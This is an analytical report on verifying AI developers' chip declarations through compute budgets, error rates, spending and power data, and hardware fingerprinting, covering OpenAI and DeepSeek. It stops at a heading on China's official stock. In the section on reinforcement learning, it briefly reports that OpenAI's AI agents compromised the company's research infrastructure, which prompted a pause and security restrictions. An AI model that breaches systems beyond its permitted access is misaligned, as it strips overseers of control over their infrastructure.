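Developers often build several products on one base model. OpenAI's reasoning models started from GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini and received further training, as did updates such as the GPT-4o version that generates images. An outsider who counted three full-size reasoning models and three updates as if OpenAI had trained each from scratch would add GPT-4o's 16 million chip-hours six more times and raise the total by 44%. Denain and Wu avoid this by counting the base model once and adding only the extra training for each later version.

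The list can also be too short. Denain and Wu leave out models that a company sold to particular customers without a public release, though they expect that most of these were adapted from a public model with little extra compute. An unreleased model from which the company distilled its public ones could have taken far more compute to train than any model on the list.

### Placing the runs on a calendar

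A yearly total doesn't show how many training runs overlapped. Suppose a party declares 30,000 chips and releases three models in a year, each of which took 43 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each run passes the single-run test. Together they took 130 million chip-hours, which also fits within the 263 million that 30,000 chips supply in a year. But if all three runs took place in the same quarter, when the declared chips could supply only 65 million chip-hours, the party must have had at least 30,000 more chips.

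It is difficult to prove that the runs overlapped. Training must have finished by the model's release date, and a model that can describe events in June was still being trained on new text in June or later. The start is harder to establish, because a party under suspicion could claim that a run went on slowly for nine months instead of the usual two to four. Construction dates, satellite images and staff statements can sometimes rule that out.

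The delay between training and release also distorts quarterly budgets. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training run probably lasted from May to September 2024, and OpenAI released the model at the end of February 2025. The one-quarter rule would place the run in late November, two months after it ended. The run took about 30% of the fleet that OpenAI's power figures imply for summer 2024. A quarterly budget based on the rule would therefore show a surplus in the summer and might show a deficit in the autumn, though OpenAI had hidden nothing. An annual budget avoids this error because the actual run and the date given by the rule both fall in 2024.

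### Why reinforcement learning blurs the categories

Training appears in the list so far as one activity, but reinforcement learning is closer to inference. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Reasoning models such as the o-series depend on this method.

Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so if the model is trained on every attempt, generation is only a quarter of the FLOP. But if the chips run at 5% of their peak speed during generation, because they are waiting for memory, and at 35% during training, generation takes 70% of the chip-hours. That share is higher if the developer discards many of the attempts.

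The FLOP of a reinforcement learning run therefore says little about how many chips it needed, and Denain and Wu's article is inconsistent on the utilisation to assume. The main text gives a range of 5% to 20%, and the appendix, which describes the settings of the simulation, gives 1% to 10%. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H800s, the difference is large:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Where the figure comes from |
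|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 million | Top of the main text's range |
| 10% | 2.8 million | Top of the appendix's range |
| 5% | 5.6 million | Bottom of the main text's range |
| 1% | 28 million | Bottom of the appendix's range |

DeepSeek's chips ran at about 20% of peak when serving customers, so the higher figures are achievable when many users keep the chips busy. A training job with fewer parallel requests could easily run at a lower percentage. The choice of figure barely affects OpenAI's 2024 total because the o-series was small, but it would largely determine the estimate for a developer that uses as much compute on reinforcement learning as on the rest of training.

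The overlap with inference also creates bookkeeping problems. A chip that generates attempts for reinforcement learning does the same kind of work as a chip that answers customers, often with the same software. An outsider who works from the accounts would count the cost as research, while one who works from a company-wide token count might count the attempts once as inference and again as training. A party that wanted to hide a forbidden run could also describe generating the attempts as evaluation or synthetic data production.

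Developers can also move chips between these uses within days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that after the company's AI agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, then put extra security restrictions on its Astra models in August. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The number assigned to reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17%, which made up about 85% of the loss and left the total almost unchanged.

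Together, the percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in question. When OpenAI could no longer use those chips for Astra, researchers quickly found other work for them. Research computing tends to expand to fill a company's capacity, so an outsider can't use a multiplier from final runs to work out how much research a party "needed" to do. The multiplier reflects only what other companies did with the chips they had.

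### AI agents as staff

The ratios from 2024 and 2025 also don't capture the very rapid growth since then in developers' internal use of AI agents, to which employees now hand much of their work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues of the use of OpenAI's agent Codex, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI also reports increases of 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold among legal staff.

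OpenAI also values this use at customer list prices. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 a day and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. A second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its October figures as $2,400 for the median researcher, 62% more than in September, and $23,000 for the 90th percentile. The median roughly quadrupled from mid-August to October, which is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

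If OpenAI's research organisation has 2,000 people who work 250 days a year, and each uses the median of $2,400 of AI a day, they use $1.2 billion a year. But the median understates the total when a few people use far more than the rest. If the top tenth use at least $23,000 a day and the next 40% at least $2,400, the average is at least $3,260 and the yearly total at least $1.6 billion. If usage follows a log-normal distribution, a common pattern for quantities with a long upper tail, the average is about $11,400 and the total $5.7 billion.

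| Assumed average per person per day | Yearly total at list prices | H100e if list price equals cost | H100e at a 43% margin | H100e at an 85% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $1.2 billion | 68,000 | 39,000 | 10,000 |
| $3,260 | $1.6 billion | 93,000 | 53,000 | 14,000 |
| $11,400 | $5.7 billion | 325,000 | 185,000 | 49,000 |

The chip counts assume that an H100e-hour costs $2 and that chips run all year. The margins are OpenAI's for 2025 and Anthropic's for early 2026. The list price includes a profit margin that a company's own staff don't pay, so at least that margin has to be subtracted before converting the price into a chip count. Even then, the counts are probably too high, because both margins are based on what customers actually paid, and many pay less than the list price.

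Caching could widen the gap further. OpenAI may or may not have valued cached tokens at their lower rate, and that choice alone changes the price of a typical agent request about fivefold.

Dollar growth also overstates chip growth when staff switch to more expensive models. OpenAI lists such switching among the possible reasons for the October increase, along with greater activity and changes in how the models and the software around them behave.

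Multiplying one October day by 250 also overstates the past year's use. If use doubled every month, the twelve months to October came to only about twice October's total, a sixth of the annualised figure. The same method understates future use if growth continues. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Starting from $5.7 billion a year at list prices, staff use would exceed that whole budget after four more doublings, or six with an 85% margin removed. So monthly doubling has to stop soon, or agents will have to take chips from experiments and customers. OpenAI's researchers might accept some of that: in a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep the agents.

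Agents also add to research computing indirectly. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, though the company notes that its available computing had grown as well. An outsider who adds a separate line for staff agents should therefore not assume that the rest of research computing has stayed at its 2024 level. They also should not add the line to a multiplier from a later year, once one exists, because that multiplier would already include the agents.

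## Putting the budget together: a worked example with error bars

An outsider can easily add up estimates for inference, research and training runs, but the total is harder to interpret because each estimate could be wrong by a large factor. This example uses an invented developer so that the outsider's estimates can be compared with the true numbers.

Suppose the developer declares 100,000 H100s and an outsider checks the declaration over a 90-day quarter. Allowing 8% for idle time leaves 92,000 chips for work. To keep the sums simple, the budget measures each kind of work by the number of chips it would keep busy for the whole quarter.

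The developer has just released a model, and the outsider infers that its final training run took 10²⁶ FLOP, about 2.6 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed and 35% utilisation, one chip can do this much in a quarter:

9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.35 × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

The run therefore needed about 37,000 chips, and the declaration passes the single-run test easily.

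The outsider then adds the rest of the developer's work:

| Work | Chips busy all quarter |
|---|---|
| Customer inference | 45,000 |
| Released model's final run | 37,000 |
| Research computing | 30,000 |
| Other final runs | 10,000 |
| Total | 122,000 |
| Available from the declared stock | 92,000 |
| Deficit | 30,000 |

If the missing chips are idle 8% of the time too, the developer has about 33,000 undeclared H100s, roughly a billion dollars of hardware.

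### How often the alarm is right

The deficit is a quarter of the total, but the estimates for inference and research could each easily be wrong by a factor of two. Suppose each has a 90% range of a factor of two in either direction, so that if the estimate is 45,000, the true figure probably lies between 22,500 and 90,000. Suppose the range for the training runs is a factor of 1.5, to cover errors in both the inferred FLOP and the assumed utilisation.

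We can apply the same budget to two developers, each with 92,000 declared chips available. The cheating developer did the amounts of work shown above, which took 122,000 chips, and used undeclared chips for the excess. The honest developer trained the same models but did less of everything else, so its work used exactly the declared chips it had available: 30,000 for inference, 15,000 for research, and 47,000 for final runs.

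The calculation assumes that errors are log-normal, so an estimate is as likely to be double the true figure as half of it. A 90% range of a factor *f* corresponds to a spread *s* = ln(*f*) ÷ 1.645, which is 0.42 for a factor of two and 0.25 for a factor of 1.5. For each item, the outsider's average estimate and its standard deviation are:

average = true figure × exp(*s*² ÷ 2)

standard deviation = average × √(exp(*s*²) − 1)

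| | Cheating: true | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Honest: true | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 45 | 49.2 | 21.7 | 30 | 32.8 | 14.5 |
| Research | 30 | 32.8 | 14.5 | 15 | 16.4 | 7.2 |
| Released model | 37 | 38.1 | 9.5 | 37 | 38.1 | 9.5 |
| Other final runs | 10 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 10 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Total | 122 | 130.4 | 27.9 | 92 | 97.6 | 18.9 |

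(Thousands of chips.)

The averages add up, and if the four errors are independent, so do the squares of the standard deviations. Treating each total as log-normal with its own average and standard deviation then gives the chance that the outsider's estimate exceeds any given number of chips.

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm whenever the estimated work would need more than the 92,000 available chips. A more cautious outsider could require the estimate to exceed that number by some margin first.

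| Alarm if estimated work exceeds | Margin over available chips | Cheating developer caught | Honest developer accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92,000 | None | 94% | 58% |
| 110,000 | 20% | 75% | 23% |
| 131,000 | 43% | 44% | 5% |
| 138,000 | 50% | 35% | 3% |
| 150,000 | 63% | 22% | 1% |

These percentages are approximate. Also matching the skew of the totals changes them by a percentage point or two, much less than the effect of the assumed error ranges.

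With no margin, the budget nearly always flags the cheating developer, but it also flags the honest one more than half the time. The honest developer's work fills its chips exactly, so any overestimate of the total triggers the alarm. Overestimates also tend to be larger than underestimates, because doubling a true figure of 30,000 adds 30,000 chips to the total, while halving it removes only 15,000. A margin of 50% nearly eliminates the false alarms, but then the cheating developer goes undetected about two times in three.

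The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose one developer in ten hides chips on this scale and the other nine resemble the honest one. About 15% of alarms would then point to a real cheat with no margin, and about 58% would with a 50% margin, though at that margin most cheats would never trigger an alarm.

An honest developer with many idle chips would be much safer from a false accusation. If its work filled only 60,000 of its 92,000 chips, the outsider would have to overestimate that work by about half to accuse it, even if the outsider allowed no margin for error. The developers most at risk are those that use their chips fully, which probably includes most of the large ones during a shortage of AI chips.

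### The same problem in nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors make the same kind of comparison with plutonium. They check the amount a plant records against what they can measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes how a plant could remove material and hope that the loss passes for measurement error. The glossary says the chance of a false alarm should generally be very small, for example 1%.

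Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisited a 1990 calculation by the physicist Marvin Miller for a large Japanese plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. Miller calculated how much plutonium would have to go missing for inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing, given a 5% chance of a false alarm. With a measurement error of only 1% and one inventory a year, the amount was 246 kilograms. The IAEA's goal was to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, about enough for one bomb.

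By the same standard, the fleet budget performs far worse, because the error in its total is about 20%. A threshold that falsely flags the honest developer 5% of the time catches the cheating one only 44% of the time. The cheating developer would be caught 95% of the time only if it did about 178,000 chips' worth of work, assuming every item in the budget grew in proportion. It would then be hiding 86,000 working chips, nearly as many as the declared stock makes available.

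Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms when the consequences of missing a diversion are severe, as airport security does. That argument applies to AI chips if an undeclared fleet could train a dangerous model. It is more persuasive when an alarm only leads to further questions than when it counts as proof of cheating. Those questions can take a long time to settle. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, the unexplained difference had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator thought the plutonium was stuck in its equipment, but inspectors could not rule out diversion without opening the equipment, which the operator refused to do until the dispute became public. Cleaning out and replacing the equipment cost $100 million, took until late 1996, and reduced the difference to less than 10 kilograms.

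Checking a developer's report of a single training run is easier, because the regulator can ask for details. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the developer's own hardware-based and parameter-based estimates, and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer broke the rules. A gap that large would be obvious in a fleet budget, but no plausible cheating would produce one. The cheating developer in the example did only a third more work than its declared chips allowed.

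### Errors that move together

The table of alarms assumes that the four errors are independent, so an overestimate of inference often cancels an underestimate of research. But some mistakes affect several items at once. If the developer used its chips more efficiently than the outsider assumed, the outsider's estimates will be too high for the released model, the other runs and any research calculated from them. Denain and Wu allowed for the same problem in their simulation.

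Nobody knows how closely the errors in a fleet budget are related. For its estimate of Anthropic's chips in 2024, Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in two years of reported cloud spending. Applying the same figure to every pair of items in the example, and then the extreme case in which all errors move together, gives:

| Relation between errors | Cheating caught, no margin | Honest accused, no margin | Cheating caught, 50% margin | Honest accused, 50% margin |
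|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94% | 58% | 35% | 3% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 85% | 53% | 37% | 8% |
| Fully correlated | 79% | 50% | 36% | 11% |

The 50% margin catches about as many cheats as before, but the false alarm rate rises from 3% to between 8% and 11%. An outsider who wrongly assumed independence would overestimate the alarm's reliability.

Repeating the check every quarter has a similar weakness. If the developers did the same work in four quarters and the outsider's errors were independent each time, the average of the four estimates would be much more precise. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the budget would then catch the cheating developer about 89% of the time instead of 44%. But the IAEA distinguishes random errors, which shrink as measurements accumulate, from systematic errors, which stay the same however often inspectors measure. Most errors in a fleet budget are probably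 systematic. An outsider who misjudges a company's prompt lengths or profit margin is likely to make the same mistake every quarter.

Better information about inference helps more than repeating the check. In the cheating developer's budget, inference accounts for about 60% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). If the outsider could narrow the range for inference from a factor of two to a factor of 1.2, perhaps with audited accounts, it would catch the cheating developer 68% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. Similar precision for the smaller training runs would make almost no difference, because they contribute less than 1% of the variance.

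### What is left for research

The comparison so far overstates how well the budget works because it assumes that the outsider's estimate of research compute tracks each developer's actual use, averaging about 33,000 chips for the cheating developer and 16,000 for the honest one. But an outsider who multiplies the compute used in the final runs by a ratio from other companies would get the same estimate for both developers, because they trained the same models.

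If the outsider's estimate of research centres on 30,000 chips for both developers, the results for the cheating developer do not change, but the budget flags the honest developer much more often. With independent errors, it does so 84% of the time with no margin and 14% of the time with a 50% margin.

Changing the figure for research doesn't solve the problem, because research tends to fill whatever capacity is left. The honest developer did 15,000 chips' worth of research because it had no other chips available. With another 20,000, it would probably have done 35,000 chips' worth.

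A better approach is to leave research out of the sum. The outsider subtracts the chips used for inference and final training runs from those available, then asks whether the remainder is plausible for research. A developer that appears to have trained a leading model with almost no experiments probably ran its experiments on other chips.

In the example, 45,000 chips for inference and 47,000 for final runs use up all 92,000, leaving nothing for research. A quarter is too short a period to judge by, because a developer may pause most of its experiments while it trains a large model and catch up afterwards. Even perfect estimates would show that the honest developer had only 15,000 chips left for research that quarter and that final runs took 76% of its R&D compute. The highest share that Denain and Wu found at any company over a year was 22.6%.

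Over longer periods the picture changes. Suppose inference stays at 45,000 chips, the declared stock does not change, and the developer has no other final runs. The 47,000 chips that the runs kept busy for one quarter then average out over a longer time:

| Period | Final runs, average chips | Left for research | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 47,000 | 0 | 100% |
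| 6 months | 23,500 | 23,500 | 50% |
| 9 months | 15,700 | 31,300 | 33% |
| 12 months | 11,750 | 35,250 | 25% |

Over a year, the same developer's budget is no longer impossible, only slightly unusual. Its final runs take 25% of R&D compute, just above the range of 9.6% to 22.6% at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, which is weak evidence of hidden chips.

A wider range of evidence would not make the 25% look more normal. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) analysed the computing behind Moshi, a speech model from the French lab Kyutai, using the project's own logs. Designing the architecture and tuning its settings took 71% of the compute, and training the final models took less than 4%. At that ratio, the invented developer's final runs would imply more than 280,000 chips used for research, three times the whole available stock. Moshi was a single project at a small lab, so its ratio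 may not apply to a company that trains much larger models, but it suggests that an honest developer's share could be lower than 9.6%.

The year's result is also sensitive to the inference estimate. If inference used 40,000 chips instead of 45,000, the share would drop to 22.6% and match MiniMax's. At the lower end of the estimate's 90% range, 22,500 chips, the share would be 17%. At the upper end, 90,000 chips, inference alone would take nearly every available chip.

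Suppose the outsider raises an alarm whenever final runs appear to take more than 22.6% of R&D compute over the year. With the same error ranges as before and independent errors, this test flags the cheating developer about 64% of the time and the honest one about 34%. If the outsider instead added the same research estimate to both budgets and set the margin to give the same false alarm rate, it would catch the cheating developer about 59% of the time. The remainder test is slightly better, and it doesn't require a guess about how much research the developer did.

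The annual test is much stronger if the developer trains several large models. If it repeated the quarter's final runs later in the year, they would average 23,500 chips and use half of its R&D compute, more than twice the highest share that Denain and Wu found. A complete list of the year's final runs is therefore more useful than a precise estimate of one of them.

Growth in the fleet makes the remainder smaller. The calculation uses 92,000 chips for the whole year, but if that was the year-end number and the stock had quadrupled over the year at a constant percentage rate, the average was about 50,000. Inference and final runs averaged almost 57,000 chips, so the annual budget would also show a deficit, unless inference had grown during the year as well.

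### What a surplus can hide

The budget can also suggest that a developer did undeclared work on declared chips. Suppose the outsider's best estimate is that the invented developer's work requires 85,000 chips instead of 122,000. That leaves 7,000 of the 92,000 available chips unexplained, which is less than 8% and far below the error in the total.

Those 7,000 chips could do about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a quarter. That is half the size of Llama 3.1 405B's final run and nearly six times DeepSeek-V3's. It is almost double the amount at which the EU requires a developer to notify the Commission, and 19 times the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The idle allowance could hide just as much, because the 8,000 chips that the outsider assumed were idle could do 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they were working.

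Scher and Thiergart propose that a developer could prove its innocence by showing that its declared uses leave too little computing for a violation. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the declared uses would have to leave fewer than about 370 chips unaccounted for over a quarter, or 0.4% of the 92,000. The error in the outsider's total is about 50 times that amount. In the Japanese plutonium example, the measurement error was about ten times the amount inspectors wanted to detect.

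A developer could also use fewer chips by running a secret training job for a whole year. About 90 chips would then be enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, though the model might be out of date by the time it was finished.

The outsider's assumption about utilisation can create or remove a surplus of this size. In training, 50% utilisation is already common, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how inspectors could check AI developers' declarations. If the outsider assumed 50% instead of 35%, the released model would need only 26,000 chips, leaving another 11,000 unexplained. Those chips could do 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50% utilisation.

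*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends high estimates of utilisation for this kind of check, because a low estimate would let an efficient developer do extra work unnoticed. But with a high estimate, an honest but less efficient developer can't account for all its chips. To limit these false alarms, the paper suggests using the best utilisation that developers achieve in practice instead of a theoretical maximum, and helping less efficient developers reach it.

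A verifier looking for undeclared chips should also assume high utilisation, which in this case protects the developer. Assuming 50% for both the released model and the other runs shrinks the original deficit of 30,000 chips to 16,000. Assuming high utilisation makes it harder to find hidden chips but easier to suspect secret work on declared chips.

The problem gets worse as fleets grow. An error of 5% would be an extraordinarily good result for an outside estimate, but 5% of a large fleet is a great deal of computing. Applying it to Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's fleet, and treating one H100e as one H100 at 35% utilisation, gives:

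| End of year | Estimated fleet (H100e) | 5% of the fleet | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 5,200 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 384,000 | 19,200 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | 1,740,000 | 87,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |

At the end of 2025, a 5% error could have hidden a training run more than twice the size of the one behind the hypothetical developer's released model. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the fleets of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold during the year. OpenAI's fleet would then reach around 7 million H100e, and a 5% error could hide about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP a quarter.

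How much this matters depends on what the verifier is trying to detect. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's fleet has grown at roughly the same rate as the largest training runs, four- to five-fold a year, so a 5% error would hide a run of about the same size relative to the leading models each year. The growth would not make detection harder for a verifier looking only for secret training runs far beyond those models. But legal limits such as 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP don't grow with the fleets. Detecting a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in one quarter means noticing about 3,700 chips, which was 3.6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023 and 0.2% two years later.

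Outside estimates of inference and research will not become that precise, so a verifier who needs to detect runs of this size has to look at what the chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that records a data centre's electricity use and searches for the regular rhythm of a training run. When the operator did not try to disguise the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the same false-alarm rate, the outside budget caught the cheating developer only 22% of the time. The two methods complement each other, because a meter at a declared site can detect training there but not on chips the developer keeps elsewhere.

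## Trying the budget on real developers and on China

The true numbers were known for the invented developer in the last example. They aren't known for real developers, but three cases have enough public evidence for a rough budget. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, and press reports have given its spending. Analysts disagree about how many chips DeepSeek has. China publishes both a daily token count and a total for its AI computing capacity. In each case, we can compare the smallest fleet that would pass the budget check with the smallest that would pass a single-run test.

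### OpenAI's bill and its power

OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 is consistent with its power figures. Together they imply a price of $2.07 per H100e-hour if the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, or $1.75 if it grew by the same number of chips each month, which would make the average fleet larger. Both prices are plausible, since Epoch AI puts one-year H100 rentals at about $3 an hour in 2023 and in the low $2s through 2024.

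A third piece of evidence comes from Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue in the year to January 2026 by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, and Epoch AI thinks it is very likely the company. Corporations often disclose a customer that accounts for more than a tenth of revenue, though Nvidia didn't say whether this one did. OpenAI's fleet would be about 13% of the 13 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

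The same check goes less well for 2024:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Average fleet, steady percentage growth | 214,000 H100e | 900,000 H100e |
| Implied price per H100e-hour | $3.63 | $2.07 |
| Average fleet, same number added each month | 244,000 H100e | 1,060,000 H100e |
| Implied price per H100e-hour | $3.18 | $1.75 |

Both prices for 2024 are above the market rate. An outsider who assumed $2.12 an hour, the middle of Epoch AI's range, would conclude that $6.8 billion had paid for an average of 365,000 H100e. That is 150,000 more than the power figures allow, and the excess would look just like a large undeclared fleet.

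The gap between the two estimates likely has ordinary explanations. OpenAI may still have been paying 2023 prices under long contracts, and its older A100s probably cost more per unit of computing speed. At $3 an hour the gap shrinks to about 45,000 H100e, and to about 15,000 if the fleet also grew by the same number of chips each month. Epoch AI considers the two methods reasonably consistent because their ranges for the end of 2024 overlap, at 297,000 to 773,000 H100e from spending and 276,000 to 485,000 from power. A verifier who required closer agreement would have flagged the best-documented fleet in the industry.

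These figures probably exclude the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models. Those chips could add 25% to OpenAI's own fleet, and Epoch AI has also given 50% as an upper bound. At 50%, they would amount to 870,000 H100e, more than SpaceXAI's whole fleet. Until April 2026, OpenAI received about a fifth of the revenue from these services, so an outsider could have estimated the total from OpenAI's share. Since the two companies renegotiated their contract that month, OpenAI has received none. A 2026 budget that starts from OpenAI's revenue will therefore miss this work.

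### A full budget for OpenAI in 2024

Comparing the bill with the power only checks one estimate of supply against another. The work is easier to estimate for 2024, because OpenAI did most of the computing for the final training runs listed earlier during that year. Those runs took about 215 million chip-hours, equivalent to 24,500 chips working all year.

Testing the budget with OpenAI's own ratio of research to final runs would be circular, because that ratio comes from the company's spending. Denain and Wu provide independent figures from two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These shares imply that OpenAI needed between 108,000 and 199,000 chips for research and final runs together. OpenAI actually spent $5 billion of its $6.8 billion compute budget on R&D, which corresponds to 157,000 chips in its average fleet. The two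 companies' shares therefore predicted OpenAI's R&D compute quite well that year.

Inference cost $1.8 billion, which would have paid for 68,000 chips for a year at $3 an hour each, or 97,000 at $2.12. Inference, research and training together come to between 176,000 and 296,000 chips. The power figures imply 214,000, which is within that range, so the budget balances.

It balances loosely, though. The lowest estimate for every run on the list, combined with MiniMax's share and the $3 price, brings the total down to 116,000 chips. OpenAI could have declared that many, left out 46% of its fleet and passed. GPT-4.5's final run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, so a single-run test would have accepted 40,000, with 81% of the fleet missing. The full budget roughly triples the floor. (Both floors lean on satellite images of GPT-4.5's cluster, and would be lower for a company whose sites nobody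 had photographed.)

For 2025, OpenAI's compute spending alone sets a better floor than that. Even at $3 per H100e-hour, $16.3 billion paid for an average of 620,000 H100e, so OpenAI could not have concealed more than about 31% of its average fleet without contradicting its own spending. A budget built from usage would have been much less useful, because ChatGPT prompts account for only 24,000 of the roughly 450,000 H100e that an even split assigns to inference. The unexplained chips could have done 10²⁷ FLOP of secret training in a quarter.

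### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

A single-run test on DeepSeek-V3 accepts a declaration of 2,048 chips, the size of the cluster that trained it. By early 2025 DeepSeek also had many customers to serve, which took an average of 1,814 chips on the day it disclosed. Its research has to be inferred from other companies. V3's final run kept only 318 chips busy when spread over a year, which gives this budget:

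| Work | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 1,814 | 1,814 |
| V3's final run, averaged over a year | 318 | 318 |
| Research | 1,090 | 3,000 |
| Total H800s | 3,200 | 5,100 |

The low column uses MiniMax's ratio and the high column uses OpenAI's. If chips were idle 8% of the time, the totals would rise to 3,500 and 5,600. Both totals still leave out the final runs of any other models from the same year and the reinforcement learning behind R1, for which DeepSeek gave no compute figure when it released the model.

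SemiAnalysis had published an estimate about ten times larger in January 2025. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100. They counted about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s and orders for many more H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China after the United States tightened its export rules. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it, and High-Flyer uses some for trading.

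Part of the dispute arose because some commentators read the figure as 50,000 H100s, which Patel and colleagues say is wrong. An H20 has only about 15% of the H100's peak speed, so if the other 30,000 chips were H20s, the whole stock came to about 24,500 H100e, and some of it may not have arrived yet. But the H20 has more and faster memory than the H100, so it does better at inference than its peak speed suggests.

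Another part was about what DeepSeek had claimed. The 2,048 chips it disclosed are the cluster for one run, so that figure and SemiAnalysis's estimate can both be right. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 study by Unemployment Labs, also estimates V3's cluster at 2,000 to 2,500 chips, but that doesn't show whether DeepSeek owned others.

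The evidence for the larger stock includes High-Flyer's purchase of 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any export restrictions, which adds about 3,200 H100e to the Hopper chips. DeepSeek's job advertisements also offered recruits access to tens of thousands of GPUs with no usage limits. The detailed breakdown comes from SemiAnalysis's own model of chip supply, which it sells to clients, so outsiders can't easily check it.

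If SemiAnalysis was right, the work in the table would have kept only 13% to 21% of DeepSeek's Hopper chips busy, measured in H100e. Trading, failed experiments and H20s still waiting for installation could account for some of the rest. A fleet budget can't show whether these explain the gap or DeepSeek had fewer chips than SemiAnalysis estimated, because it counts chips only through the work they do.

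If DeepSeek had declared 2,048 H800s in early 2025, it would have passed the single-run test but fallen at least 1,200 chips short of what the budget required. If it had declared 5,200, it would have passed both. But if SemiAnalysis's larger estimate of DeepSeek's stock is right, a declaration of 5,200 would have left out more than 19,000 H100 equivalents, enough for 15 training runs the size of V3's every quarter.

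### The chips behind DeepSeek V4

The argument since then has been more about which chips DeepSeek uses than how many. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* summarises an article in The Information, in which six unnamed sources said that DeepSeek had obtained "several thousand" Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from sale to China without a licence. The sources described a smuggling ring that used fake data centres as fronts. Nvidia called such reports far-fetched. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Ditches US Chip Giants Nvidia, AMD for V4 Launch* says US officials have also alleged that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips. It cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek withheld early access to its V4 model from Nvidia and AMD and worked with Huawei instead.

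Unemployment Labs found evidence in the models themselves. Training starts from random numbers that a chip generates, and their pattern depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of those first values survive in the finished model. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting seed and layout for ones that reproduced the traces. V3 matched the Hopper generation. V4-Flash matched Nvidia's B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which are all Blackwell chips.

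A search that large will turn up matches by luck, and the researchers expected the best of those to reach about 8 sigma (standard deviations from what chance would normally produce). The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models they identified, from four Chinese companies, was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had named it. It identifies the chip that created a model's starting values, which was probably also the chip used for training. It can't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. It also can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it only partly confirms DeepSeek's account of V3's hardware.

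A count of chip-hours would have missed this. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips (5,100 to 6,300 H100e) for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000 chips. The 20,000 H800s and H100s that SemiAnalysis credited to DeepSeek could have done the same work, so a declaration that listed those and no Blackwells would have passed both the single-run test and the budget. The fingerprint was needed to show that such a list left out at least some Blackwells.

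DeepSeek's compute budget may become harder to check with its next model, V5, because outsiders know less about the hardware. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs and will probably rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. Utilisation and inference speeds measured on Nvidia chips would then be poor guides to DeepSeek's fleet.

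### China's official stock

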